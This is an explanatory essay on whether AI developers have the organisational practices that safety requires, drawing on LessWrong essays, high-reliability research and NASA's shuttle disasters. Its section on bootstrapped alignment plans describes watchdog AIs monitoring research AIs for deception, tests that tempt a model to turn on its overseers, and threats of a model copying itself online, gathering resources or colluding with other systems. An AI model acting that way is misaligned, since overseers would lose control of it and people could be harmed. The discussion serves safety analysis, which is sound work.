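# Organisational adequacy in AI safety: what an AI developer's operations must include beyond excellence

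## What organisational adequacy means and how it differs from excellence

Organisational adequacy is a standard for judging whether an organisation is fit to do a particular kind of dangerous work. An organisation meets it by having every practice that the safety of the work depends on, each at the level the work needs. In AI safety, writers apply the standard to companies that build frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable level yet built. Many of the practices sound mundane. For example, somebody looks for danger signs before a stronger model runs, somebody with no stake in the deadline can refuse permission, and the staff already know how they will spend their days if the work stops.

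Operational excellence means doing ordinary work unusually well, with strong staff, fast delivery and products that rarely break. An AI developer can have all of that and still have nobody able to stop a training run. Excellence also carries over to new work, since good engineers tend to be good at whatever their company does next, but adequacy has to be judged separately for each activity. A company can be adequate for running a website and far from adequate for training a model that might copy itself onto other people's computers.

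Two essays brought the idea into AI safety, both on LessWrong, a forum where the risks of advanced AI are often discussed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) lists what a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would need before a conscientious researcher should join it. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the list in 2017, and MIRI staff published it after repeatedly failing to produce a revision they liked. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Raymond Arnold (2023), who works on the team that runs LessWrong, argued that the best-known plans for building AI safely depend on a kind of organisation that the planners seldom mention. Both men argue from the logic of the plans and from what they have seen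 of people at work, and neither reports a study. Arnold also draws on about ten hours' reading on aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations and hospitals.

### The habits of high-reliability organisations

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) summarises Arnold's reading on high-reliability organisations, which run complex, hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than anyone would expect. Researchers first studied a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control operation and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety network, reports that an aircraft takes off from or lands on a carrier's deck every 48 to 60 seconds, and that everyone on deck has the authority and the duty to adjust operations to keep them safe.

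The standard account of how such organisations work comes from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*. They attribute five habits to them:

- *Preoccupation with failure:* people treat any small lapse as a symptom that something may be wrong with the whole system.
- *Reluctance to simplify:* they distrust neat explanations, and the feeling of having seen a problem before makes them more careful.
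- *Sensitivity to operations:* they keep track of what is happening on the front line, whatever the plan says should be happening.
- *Commitment to resilience:* they assume that something will fail, and they practise catching it and recovering.
- *Deference to expertise:* in trouble, the decision moves to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

Much of this depends on how people interpret a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Most people find a near miss reassuring because the system coped. According to PSNet, staff in a high-reliability organisation treat it as a chance to find out what is wrong. The opposite habit is normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed it. One reader of Arnold's essay described this happening in a laboratory where his wife had worked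 with the COVID virus. Her colleagues wore pressurised suits, had advanced degrees, and had completed a month's safety training and an exam. When a suit signalled that its filter or battery needed replacing, they decided it could wait. The anecdote is second-hand and comes from an anonymous commenter, but it is typical of the problem in that the people involved were neither stupid nor ignorant of the danger.

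Weick and Sutcliffe illustrate the five habits with a fire in which most of them were missing. In May 2000 a crew lit a preventive fire near Los Alamos, New Mexico, to burn off 300 acres. The crew could not put out the inner edge of the first strip. Around midnight the man in charge, Mike Powell, sent the most exhausted people home, and at three in the morning a dispatcher said he couldn't approve a fresh crew. Each of these weak signals got a weak response. Three days after the crew lit the fire, wind drove it towards the town. It destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

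One detail of that story shows that skill is not enough for adequacy, because people can carry out the wrong procedure well. Before the burn, Powell rated its difficulty on a scale of 1, 2 and 3, but the Park Service's proper scale was 1, 3 and 5. Somebody had posted the wrong scale on the internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. Powell used the posted scale correctly. On the proper scale, the same judgements would have rated the burn as moderately to highly complex, which would have required more people on hand, and he was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn.

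Process maturity also has this limit. It measures how far an organisation has defined a practice, follows it, checks it and improves it, so that it doesn't depend on particular individuals. But a mature practice may not suit the hazard, and the organisation may lack other practices it needs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly tells auditors to look beyond whether an AI company has safety policies. It borrows a scale of cultures from safety engineering, from worst to best: pathological (blame and denial), reactive, bureaucratic, proactive and generative. A company with many policies but little curiosity about its own weaknesses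 would presumably be near the middle of the scale.

That ladder grades safety culture, the shared habits that determine what people do about risk when the rules don't cover a situation or take time to follow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies systems-safety research to AI, argues that culture affects which safety actions people find possible and legitimate, but that people still have to carry them out. It therefore warns against treating culture as the missing ingredient. An engineer in a good culture will feel free to report a strange result, but somebody must also have set up a place to send the report and given a colleague the job of reading it.

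### The unstated step in plans for safe AI

Arnold starts from a family of plans for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. He calls the family "carefully bootstrapped alignment". He had heard one version in a talk by Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, and OpenAI had put forward something similar. Stripped down, the plans go like this:

1. Build weak AI, and use it to work out how to align stronger AI.
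2. Raise the AI's power carefully, keep it in check with a mix of techniques, and use each more capable version to make further progress on alignment.
3. Run an organisation that really does apply those techniques every time, and that halts the project when the next version would be too dangerous.
4. Arrive at powerful, aligned AI and do something useful with it.

Arnold added step 3, which people who describe these plans typically assume without stating. They argue about whether weak AI can help with the hard parts of the problem (step 1) and whether today's techniques will still work on something much cleverer than a person (step 2). Arnold grants both steps for the sake of argument and asks what the organisation would have to be like.

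In Shlegeris's version, as Arnold remembered it, some AIs do alignment research, others interpret how the research AIs work, and watchdog AIs monitor all of them for deception or long-range planning. Staff also give a system what looks like a chance to turn against the people overseeing it and watch what it does. These measures protect people only if someone acts on the information they produce. Before each increase in capability, someone has to ask whether the next version is safe to run, including whether it might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering resources, or whether many such systems might act together against people. Any one of these failures would make it unsafe, so being confident that one of them is impossible is not enough to show that the system is safe.

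An organisation has to be able to answer "no" each time it decides whether to proceed. Arnold cites an argument by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, that a process's "yes" deserves no trust if the process could never produce a "no". Arnold therefore wants everyone with power in the organisation to see being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He includes senior engineers because they could take what they know to another company. If people with power don't see it that way, he thinks the plan is in effect to build AGI and cause a catastrophe.

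Arnold expects trouble for mostly managerial reasons. Care is annoying and slows people down, and employees who don't believe in the danger will get round the procedures or follow them to the letter while ignoring their purpose. Some of these employees will have a point, since a lot of security procedure is for show and engineers remember being subjected to it. A former laboratory worker told Arnold that people in biology labs generally put in the least safety effort they can get away with, while their managers argue for the laxest safety classification they can defend. Others told him that some rules are so strict, such as washing one's hands for a full fifteen minutes, that staff think they exist to protect the institution from blame.

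People miss signals because the failures Arnold worries about are subtle, and because inconvenient facts are especially hard to notice when noticing them would mean abandoning a major plan.

Suppose a manager does notice and calls a halt. Projects are hard to stop, and the staff now need something to do. If the manager tells them to stop everything, they become demoralised. If she leaves them to find their own work, some will carry on making the AI more capable, without supervision. If she finds tasks for them all, she has less attention for the dangerous system. Employees who haven't been told what will happen to them in a pause may fear for their jobs, and that conversation is awkward enough that managers keep putting it off. Arnold says he has watched managers put off decisions even when everyone already knew the right answer.

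Staff can also leave. A researcher who thinks the pause is silly can continue the work at a company that isn't pausing, so the pause works only if the people most eager to continue have accepted the reason for it. Getting the whole company to adopt the careful plan is an earlier difficulty, since a safety team may follow it faithfully while the product teams continue regardless.

The argument is strong because it does not depend on how technically hard alignment is. Even someone quite optimistic about steps 1 and 2 should want to know who is looking after step 3. But the argument includes no count of how often halts fail.

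### Trust in general and competence in particular

In a comment under his essay, Arnold reports asking someone which organisations would count as adequate. The person listed some they trusted and, when asked, agreed that Arnold's own employer, Lightcone Infrastructure, would count too. Arnold replied that he did not consider it a high-reliability organisation. His team moved fast and broke things, and its faulty code once took down the LessWrong front page on Petrov Day, which commemorates a Soviet officer who declined to treat a false alarm as a nuclear attack. He found this embarrassing but not especially worrying, because breaking a website for a day is a small harm and speed was a reasonable choice for that work. He thought that if Lightcone ever decided to build AGI, it would first have to change its culture a great deal.

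The person Arnold was talking to had ranked organisations by something like good character. Arnold was asking whether an organisation has the specific habits needed to work with this particular hazard. He regards sincere concern about the danger, among leaders and the best researchers, as one important requirement among several. This is the nearest he comes to separating adequacy from excellence, and he doesn't keep the two apart in his wording. He refers to top researchers and "other forms of operational excellence" beyond those he is discussing, as if reliability were one more kind of excellence. Still, he is clearly saying that Lightcone had real virtues but not the ones needed for the job he was imagining.

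### One priority or three

When Arnold talked to people at AI companies, they agreed that all this was important. He thought it was among their top seven priorities but would not happen unless it was in the top three. He admits that this is a strong claim he may not be able to argue for persuasively, and he bases it on a decade of trying to do difficult things with the culture of groups. He says that an organisation that names ten top priorities has none. Steering a culture takes prolonged attention, including noticing when it has turned out subtly wrong, and somebody has to own the work with the chief executive's clear backing. He guessed that the change takes about eight years, based on one hospital group's figures, which he only half believed. He therefore advised large AI companies to start at once, and small ones to stay small until they had a culture they trusted and a plan for keeping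 it as they grew.

A reader called rpglover64 objected that three top priorities are too many. A company's first priority will too often override everything below it, so adequacy in second or third place is hardly a priority. Yet a company that puts adequacy first will probably never get started. The reader cited a Twitter thread by the engineer Dan Luu, available on LessWrong as *dan luu on "you can only communicate one top priority"* (2023). When Luu joined Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, colleagues told him that its greatest risk was more global outages, after which major customers would leave for good. But the vice-presidents talked only about speed. They feared that if they asked for both speed and reliability, people would use each as an excuse for missing the other. Luu came to think they were right, because he had seen a mixed message work at a start-up but never in a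 major division of a large company.

Arnold largely conceded the point about messages. He replied that a company can communicate only one top priority to its employees, but a small leadership team can hold several, as long as it regards anything outside its top three as at serious risk and anything outside its top five as more or less abandoned. He also doubted that "priority" was the right word for what he wanted.

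I would put the difficulty elsewhere, in the ending of the Azure story.

Microsoft's leaders eventually began to stress reliability instead of speed at Azure, and when Luu checked some time later, Azure was more reliable than Google's cloud and close to Amazon's. Putting speed first and safety later worked there because the business could survive even a bad outage and fix the problems afterwards. Plenty of people at AI companies similarly hope to accelerate now and pause later, but that plan fails if one mistake in the fast phase can't be undone.

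Another commenter on Luu's thread suggested that large organisations get round this by putting nuance into policies and rules, and leaving the single slogan to steer daily decisions. Other industries do this with safety by giving certain people standing powers that hold whatever the current message is. Readers of Arnold's essay gave several examples. One is stop-work authority, the recognised right of a named person, or of anyone at all, to halt work they judge unsafe. Someone replied that this was their dream for AI labs, but still several steps away. Regulated manufacturers employ quality engineers whose whole job is to approve or block each change. Such a body is an independent technical authority if it can refuse approval on safety grounds and is not bound by the project's schedule or budget. An engineer who had worked on chips and self-driving cars described verification teams, often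 bigger than the design teams, that keep a safety case up to date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe.

Arnold reviewed his own work in January 2024 without much enthusiasm. His first notes on high reliability had not given him a clear model of how it works, and he wasn't sure his use of the hospital figures was justified. He had spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't put more weight on high reliability before the effort petered out. Anthropic had meanwhile announced a policy tying its safeguards to the capability of its models, in language that seemed to him to draw on biosecurity practice. He couldn't decide whether the policy would effectively constrain the company, but he thought it was plausibly a step in the right direction.

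### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky's list is older and more demanding than Arnold's essay. An AI researcher asked him what "minimal, adequate, and good" performance would look like on each of six dimensions. He answered with grades called token, improving and adequate, and added higher grades where he could think of any.

| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate | Above adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
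| **Trustworthy command:** the people with legal and practical control deserve it | Nobody in power opposes the very idea of aligning AI | A contract gives control of the technology to the research group that understands alignment, and not to the board | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the AI | *Excellent:* no local authority can step in and undo safety measures |
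| **Research closure:** the project can keep its findings to itself | Staff tolerate secrecy, and a researcher can decline to publish at some personal cost | A closed group inside the project keeps dangerous findings, with the leaders' support | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and information reaches only those who need it | None |
| **Operational security:** outsiders cannot steal the code | Strangers cannot wander through the building | An amateur could not steal the code; files carry encryption and the closed group signs secrecy agreements | A major government could not steal it quietly without unusual effort; all staff pass clearance-style screening; the code runs offline in a guarded room | *Excellent:* military-grade security |
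| **Common good commitment:** the project aims at everyone's benefit | Leaders don't openly long to be dictators, and speak vaguely of sharing | Leaders explicitly favour being good to people, and would release a cancer cure if they had one and could | A long-run commitment to something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, with restraint about acting on every bright idea meanwhile | None |
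| **Alignment mindset:** the project grasps how hard and dangerous alignment is | Some leaders vaguely see that AI won't obey by default, and have hired people to work on it | The safety group's technical work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect alignment to take extra effort | A technical lead who has proved able to invent deep new measures has almost unlimited authority, and staff write down and monitor the assumptions that safety rests on | None |
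| **Resources:** the project can compete at the frontier | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | It can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the field | A two-year lead over anyone else | *Excellent:* one leading project that good people join, with weaker rivals. *Unrealistic:* a single global project with no rivals |

Yudkowsky says he tends to "divide things sharply" into adequate and not adequate, and that he supplied the grades because the researcher had asked for them. He describes "improving" as a kind of inadequate.

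His "excellent" describes unusually favourable surroundings and has little to do with operational excellence in the ordinary sense. Only command, security and resources have such a grade, and he suspects that trying to reach it for command or security would do harm. For command, freedom from outside interference might require a government to protect the project, and lobbying for that would probably make matters worse worldwide. Military-grade security would come from institutions whose command he doesn't trust. Talent and speed, which people usually admire in a technology company, count as resources in his scheme, and having plenty of them doesn't make up for inadequacy elsewhere. In 2017 he thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for adequate resources, but added that it would still need to be adequate on the other dimensions.

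The same logic applies to mergers. If a project with adequate closure joins one whose closure is merely improving, Yudkowsky grades the result as improving, because the careful group is now part of a less closed organisation. If one partner screens its staff thoroughly and the other only has them sign secrecy agreements, the merged project includes unscreened people and again gets the lower grade.

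In the discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that under trustworthy command, non-technical leaders cannot interfere, and do not object, if technical leaders need to delete a code base or abort the project. Commitment to the common good includes leaders having the moral humility not to rush to carry out every idea that sounds good to them. MIRI's 2017 strategy statement, which Bensinger quotes under Yudkowsky's list, used "operationally adequate" to describe a project that had all six properties and heavily prioritised alignment work. MIRI did not believe any such project existed at the time.

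Some of this list depends on Yudkowsky's forecast. He sets the bar for closure and security where he does because he expects at least a year in which the AI is not yet aligned well enough to be useful, but anyone who stole it could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. A reader who expects less danger would still want good security, but might accept a lower bar and see more value in publishing. Alignment mindset is hard for an outside inspector to assess, because Yudkowsky offers no instructions that a weak project could follow to improve on it, and says that in practice a project would have to trust him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Readers with a different forecast can still adopt the form of the standard, which is a list of requirements drawn from the hazard, with a threshold for each and no credit for exceeding it.

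### Why the weakest practice matters most

Arnold warns that a company can succeed on every point except one and still cause a catastrophe. A small calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose safety depends on six practices, all of them necessary. Five hold with probability 0.99 and the sixth, say the ability to pause, holds with probability 0.5. The numbers are invented. If the practices succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that all six hold is the product:

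0.99⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

Now let the company work on its strengths. It cuts the failure rate of each of the five good practices tenfold, to one in a thousand, which in most industries would be a heroic achievement:

0.999⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 0.50

That buys about two percentage points, and even five perfect practices could not lift the total above 0.50. If the company leaves the five alone and raises the weak practice to 0.9, the result is very different:

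0.99⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.86

The original company averages about 0.91 across its six practices. A company that scored 0.9 on all six would have a slightly lower average but a better chance of all six holding, about 0.53. Any assessment based on total marks will tend to rank the two companies in the wrong order.

Even 0.86 is less reassuring than it seems, because a plan like the one Arnold describes requires a new decision before each increase in capability. If all six practices have to hold at five successive steps, and the steps are independent, the chance falls to about 0.46.

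The most worrying assumption in these calculations is that the practices fail independently. Correlation alone changes little in the starting example, because six practices with those probabilities all hold together between 45 and 50 per cent of the time, however they are linked. A shared cause does more damage when it lowers the probabilities themselves at the worst moment. Schedule pressure is the obvious candidate, since the same deadline shortens the tests, tires the reviewers and makes a pause unwelcome. At the improved company, the chance that all six practices hold is 0.86. If a rushed release lowered the five strong practices from 0.99 to 0.9 and the weak one from 0.9 to 0.5, that chance would drop to about 0.30. Managers would not see this drop in figures they had collected in calm months.

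Pressure also makes backups less reliable, because it can make safeguards fail at the same time. Suppose either of two safeguards would be enough, and each fails independently one time in a hundred. Both then fail together one time in ten thousand. But if all the failures come in the rushed tenth of the year, when each safeguard fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a thousand. That is ten times as often, even though each safeguard still fails one time in a hundred over the whole year. Weick and Sutcliffe say each small error should be taken seriously because small errors can coincide. At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 killed three thousand people by the first count, they list a missing isolation plate, faulty storage tanks, gauges and alarms that didn't work, manuals in a language that staff couldn't read, and a high turnover of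 experienced workers.

A company can't estimate these probabilities from its accident record, because a pause procedure that would work only half the time causes no accidents until the company needs to pause. Engineers in hazardous industries face the same problem in process safety, which aims to prevent rare major accidents, such as explosions, rather than everyday injuries. They track leading indicators, which measure the state of the safeguards before any accident happens, such as the number of overdue inspections. An AI developer might similarly track how long a warning from its monitoring system waits before somebody reads it.

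## Challenger and Columbia: how NASA came to accept warning signs

NASA's space shuttles flew 113 times between April 1981 and February 2003, and two of those flights ended in the deaths of all seven crew members. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had breached its left wing during the launch. NASA's engineers had known about both faults for years and had discussed them in repeated reviews, but most of the people responsible had come to regard the faults as normal.

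### What the O-rings did, and how they failed

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to the design of the shuttle's two boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built each booster from four steel cases stacked on end, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Two rubber O-rings ran round each joint between the cases (a "field joint") to keep the burning gas in. The designers expected the rising pressure at ignition to push a layer of putty towards the rings, compressing the air in front of it and forcing the primary ring into the gap. If that ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the gap in the same way. They did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

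Tests cast doubt on this as early as 1977, when engineers pressurised a case with water to about one and a half times its working pressure. The joint bent open, although calculations had predicted it would close. This widened the gap just when the rings had to fill it, and the secondary ring could lose contact altogether. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He wrote two more memos, which his branch chief signed, and the Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the joint's movement mattered much.

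Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup. It moved the joint from category 1R, for parts with a backup, to category 1, for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next flight. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still relied on the secondary ring in their arguments, and some of their documents listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

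Meanwhile, NASA kept finding damaged O-rings in the boosters it recovered from the sea for reuse, in both the field joints and the nozzle joint.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the headquarters review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory; headquarters accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
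| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable"; an 18-page analysis reached headquarters as one chart, with no mention of temperature |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | Marshall formally barred further launches until someone resolved the problem, then waived the bar for each flight |
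| October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint, and soot past the primary ring in two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review before the next flight |

NASA accepted more damage as the damage got worse. In 1984, the worst erosion Thiokol thought possible was only five thousandths of an inch less than the worst it had shown an O-ring could survive. A year later, a ring in a nozzle joint lost nearly twice the maximum Thiokol had thought possible. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation had assumed the ring would seal, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too.

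Mulloy's remedy was to raise the pressure of the leak check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings, but at low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty primary ring. Higher pressure fixed this but also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the ring at ignition. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 per cent after the first increase in pressure, and to 88 per cent after the second. Thiokol and Marshall both knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the primary ring could seal.

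In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised the reasoning behind these decisions. Officials had noted that the erosion was only a third as deep as a ring could withstand, and had called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but the designer never meant the beam to crack, so there is no safety factor.

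Mulloy himself had imposed the bar on launches in July 1985, and he waived it six times in a row. Neither headquarters nor the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston knew about it, although NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Johnson. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo proposing to close this one while he was still on a team trying to fix it. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986 the staff who ran Marshall's tracking system marked the problem closed by mistake, and Challenger flew five days later without a waiver.

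Some engineers never accepted the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice-president in July 1985 that a failure in a field joint would cost lives. His colleague Robert Ebeling began an October report on the repair team's progress with the word "HELP!" By December Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. He later told a commissioner that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

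### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and that flight came back with soot "just like coal" in its joints. In flight, the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had since tested how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

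Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference at 8.45 that evening. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F. According to the Rogers Commission's record of the testimony, Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, what he thought, and Kilminster supported the engineers. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had never had a temperature limit for the joints and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

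Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. Arnold Thompson, another Thiokol engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to launch, and Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

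Lund later tried to explain his change of mind. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the booster was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Boisjoly had noticed the same reversal and attributed it to NASA's comments. When NASA asked him for numbers, he had none, although he had been trying to get better test data since October. He did tell them that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data.

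The engineers could not have met this standard even with perfect knowledge. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that if Boisjoly had somehow proved that the seals would fail, he would have turned out to be wrong, because five of the six field joints on Challenger's boosters held. The engineers had good evidence that the cold made failure more likely, but that is a reason to stop only if someone has to show that the crew will be safe, rather than that they are in danger.

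They also had more evidence than they used. The discussion compared only the flights with damaged rings, and among those the damage seemed unrelated to temperature, since soot had got past a ring at 75°F as well. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are added. By the Commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

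C(7,4) ÷ C(24,4) = 35 ÷ 10,626 ≈ 1 in 300

One of the twenty warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody inspected them. Leaving that flight out changes the result to about 1 in 250. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had done this analysis before the launch.

Later that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager at Johnson. He told Aldrich that the ships waiting to recover the boosters had run into bad weather, but he did not mention the argument about the seals because he considered it a matter for Marshall, which Marshall had settled. An Air Force general on the Commission later told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission also noted, in a chapter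 called "The Silent Safety Program", that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

At lift-off the joints were colder than on any previous flight. The Commission listed them at 31°F, but a U.S. House of Representatives inquiry (1986) reported that Thiokol later calculated that the failed joint was at 16°F, because the supercold fuel in the neighbouring tank had drawn heat from it.

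Thiokol in effect had a veto that night, since Hardy had said he would not override the company. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave up that veto to accommodate a major customer. A right to stop work is much less effective when its holder depends on the goodwill of the people who want to proceed.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers gave figures of about 1 in 100, and managers about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He found the same spread for the main engines alone:

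| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a mature design built with special care might have a failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably could not reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that a crewed vehicle was different and that its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

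The shuttle's flight record supports the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about 31 per cent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Harry Jones traces the problem to the Moon programme in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. He argues that estimates of the chance of another fatal accident were so alarming that NASA's managers stopped producing them, and that the shuttle's designers then accepted a risk nobody had measured. That would help explain how people could keep believing an estimate of 1 in 100,000 while working every day with engineers who did not.

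Feynman also examined the main engines to see whether the booster project was unusual. He thought the engineering there was generally good, but found that NASA had gradually relaxed its rules in the same way. It had started with a rule from civil aviation that a part may run for only half as long as test samples have run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest crack had appeared. It then stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman remarked that this had turned a flight safety problem into a maintenance problem.

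### Columbia and the foam

Managers described the foam in the same terms in 2003. The shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, and the original design requirements did not allow any of it to break off and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every flight. One wedge of it, the left bipod ramp, had come off on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures. Orbiters returned with damaged heat-resistant tiles, but NASA had budgeted for replacing tiles from the start, so the foam seemed to be one more cause of a routine expense.

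After Challenger, NASA had begun to separate familiar anomalies, which it called "in-family", from unfamiliar ones so that the unfamiliar ones would get more attention. As a result, the familiar ones, including foam loss, got less. In October 2002 a large piece of the foam ramp struck and damaged part of a booster. Managers had formally classified every earlier loss from the ramp as an in-flight anomaly, but they gave this one a lower status and set the deadline for dealing with it after the next launch. They then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch. Nobody had tested what the foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

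About 82 seconds into Columbia's flight, a piece of the ramp hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. It was the largest they had ever seen, and groups formed at several NASA centres to study it without waiting for orders. The films were poor, so the engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

People at the Kennedy Space Center asked the Defense Department directly for pictures of the wing. The shuttle programme's managers cancelled the request and apologised to the military for the failure to use "proper channels". The team assessing the damage also asked for pictures, through the engineering department. Managers told the team to show a "mandatory need" for them but did not explain how. The team could not establish how badly the foam had damaged the wing without seeing it, so it could not prove that it needed the pictures without already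 having them. The investigators saw that, as in 1986, the burden of proof had been reversed, and engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe.

The team's doubts did not reach the mission management team. Discouraged, its members left a slide about the need for better pictures out of their presentation. They described their computer analysis of the damage as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who heard them thought it was rigorous and gave the mission management team a spoken summary that omitted the uncertainties. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had said repeatedly that foam was a maintenance matter. She was also due to manage the launch of the next mission, which a serious finding would have delayed. Engineers at Langley, another NASA centre, had shared their worries by e-mail and run landing simulations after hours. Asked later why they hadn't told the programme's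 managers, they answered that people "need to stick to their expertise".

Columbia was in orbit for sixteen days, and its managers had two weeks to consider the warning signs. They still accepted them, as NASA had with Challenger, when the engineers had only a few hours on the night before launch. This suggests that haste alone does not explain the Challenger decision.

### Flawed decisions or ordinary compliance

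The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision-making process. It thought the officials who approved the launch would probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts, which they didn't because managers at Marshall tended to contain problems and solve them internally. This suggests the fairly direct remedy of replacing the managers, requiring their successors to report bad news upwards, and keeping a record of every waiver.

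In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation, which she first developed in her 1996 book on Challenger, the source of the phrase "normalisation of deviance". She argues that each decision made sense to the people who made it, given what they had already seen. The shuttle came back from every mission with dozens of things wrong, so an anomaly was not alarming in itself. When a clean flight followed one with damage, it suggested that the engineers had fixed the cause. An extreme case, like the cold of January 1985, seemed too unusual to recur. Once damage appeared often enough, engineers took it as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

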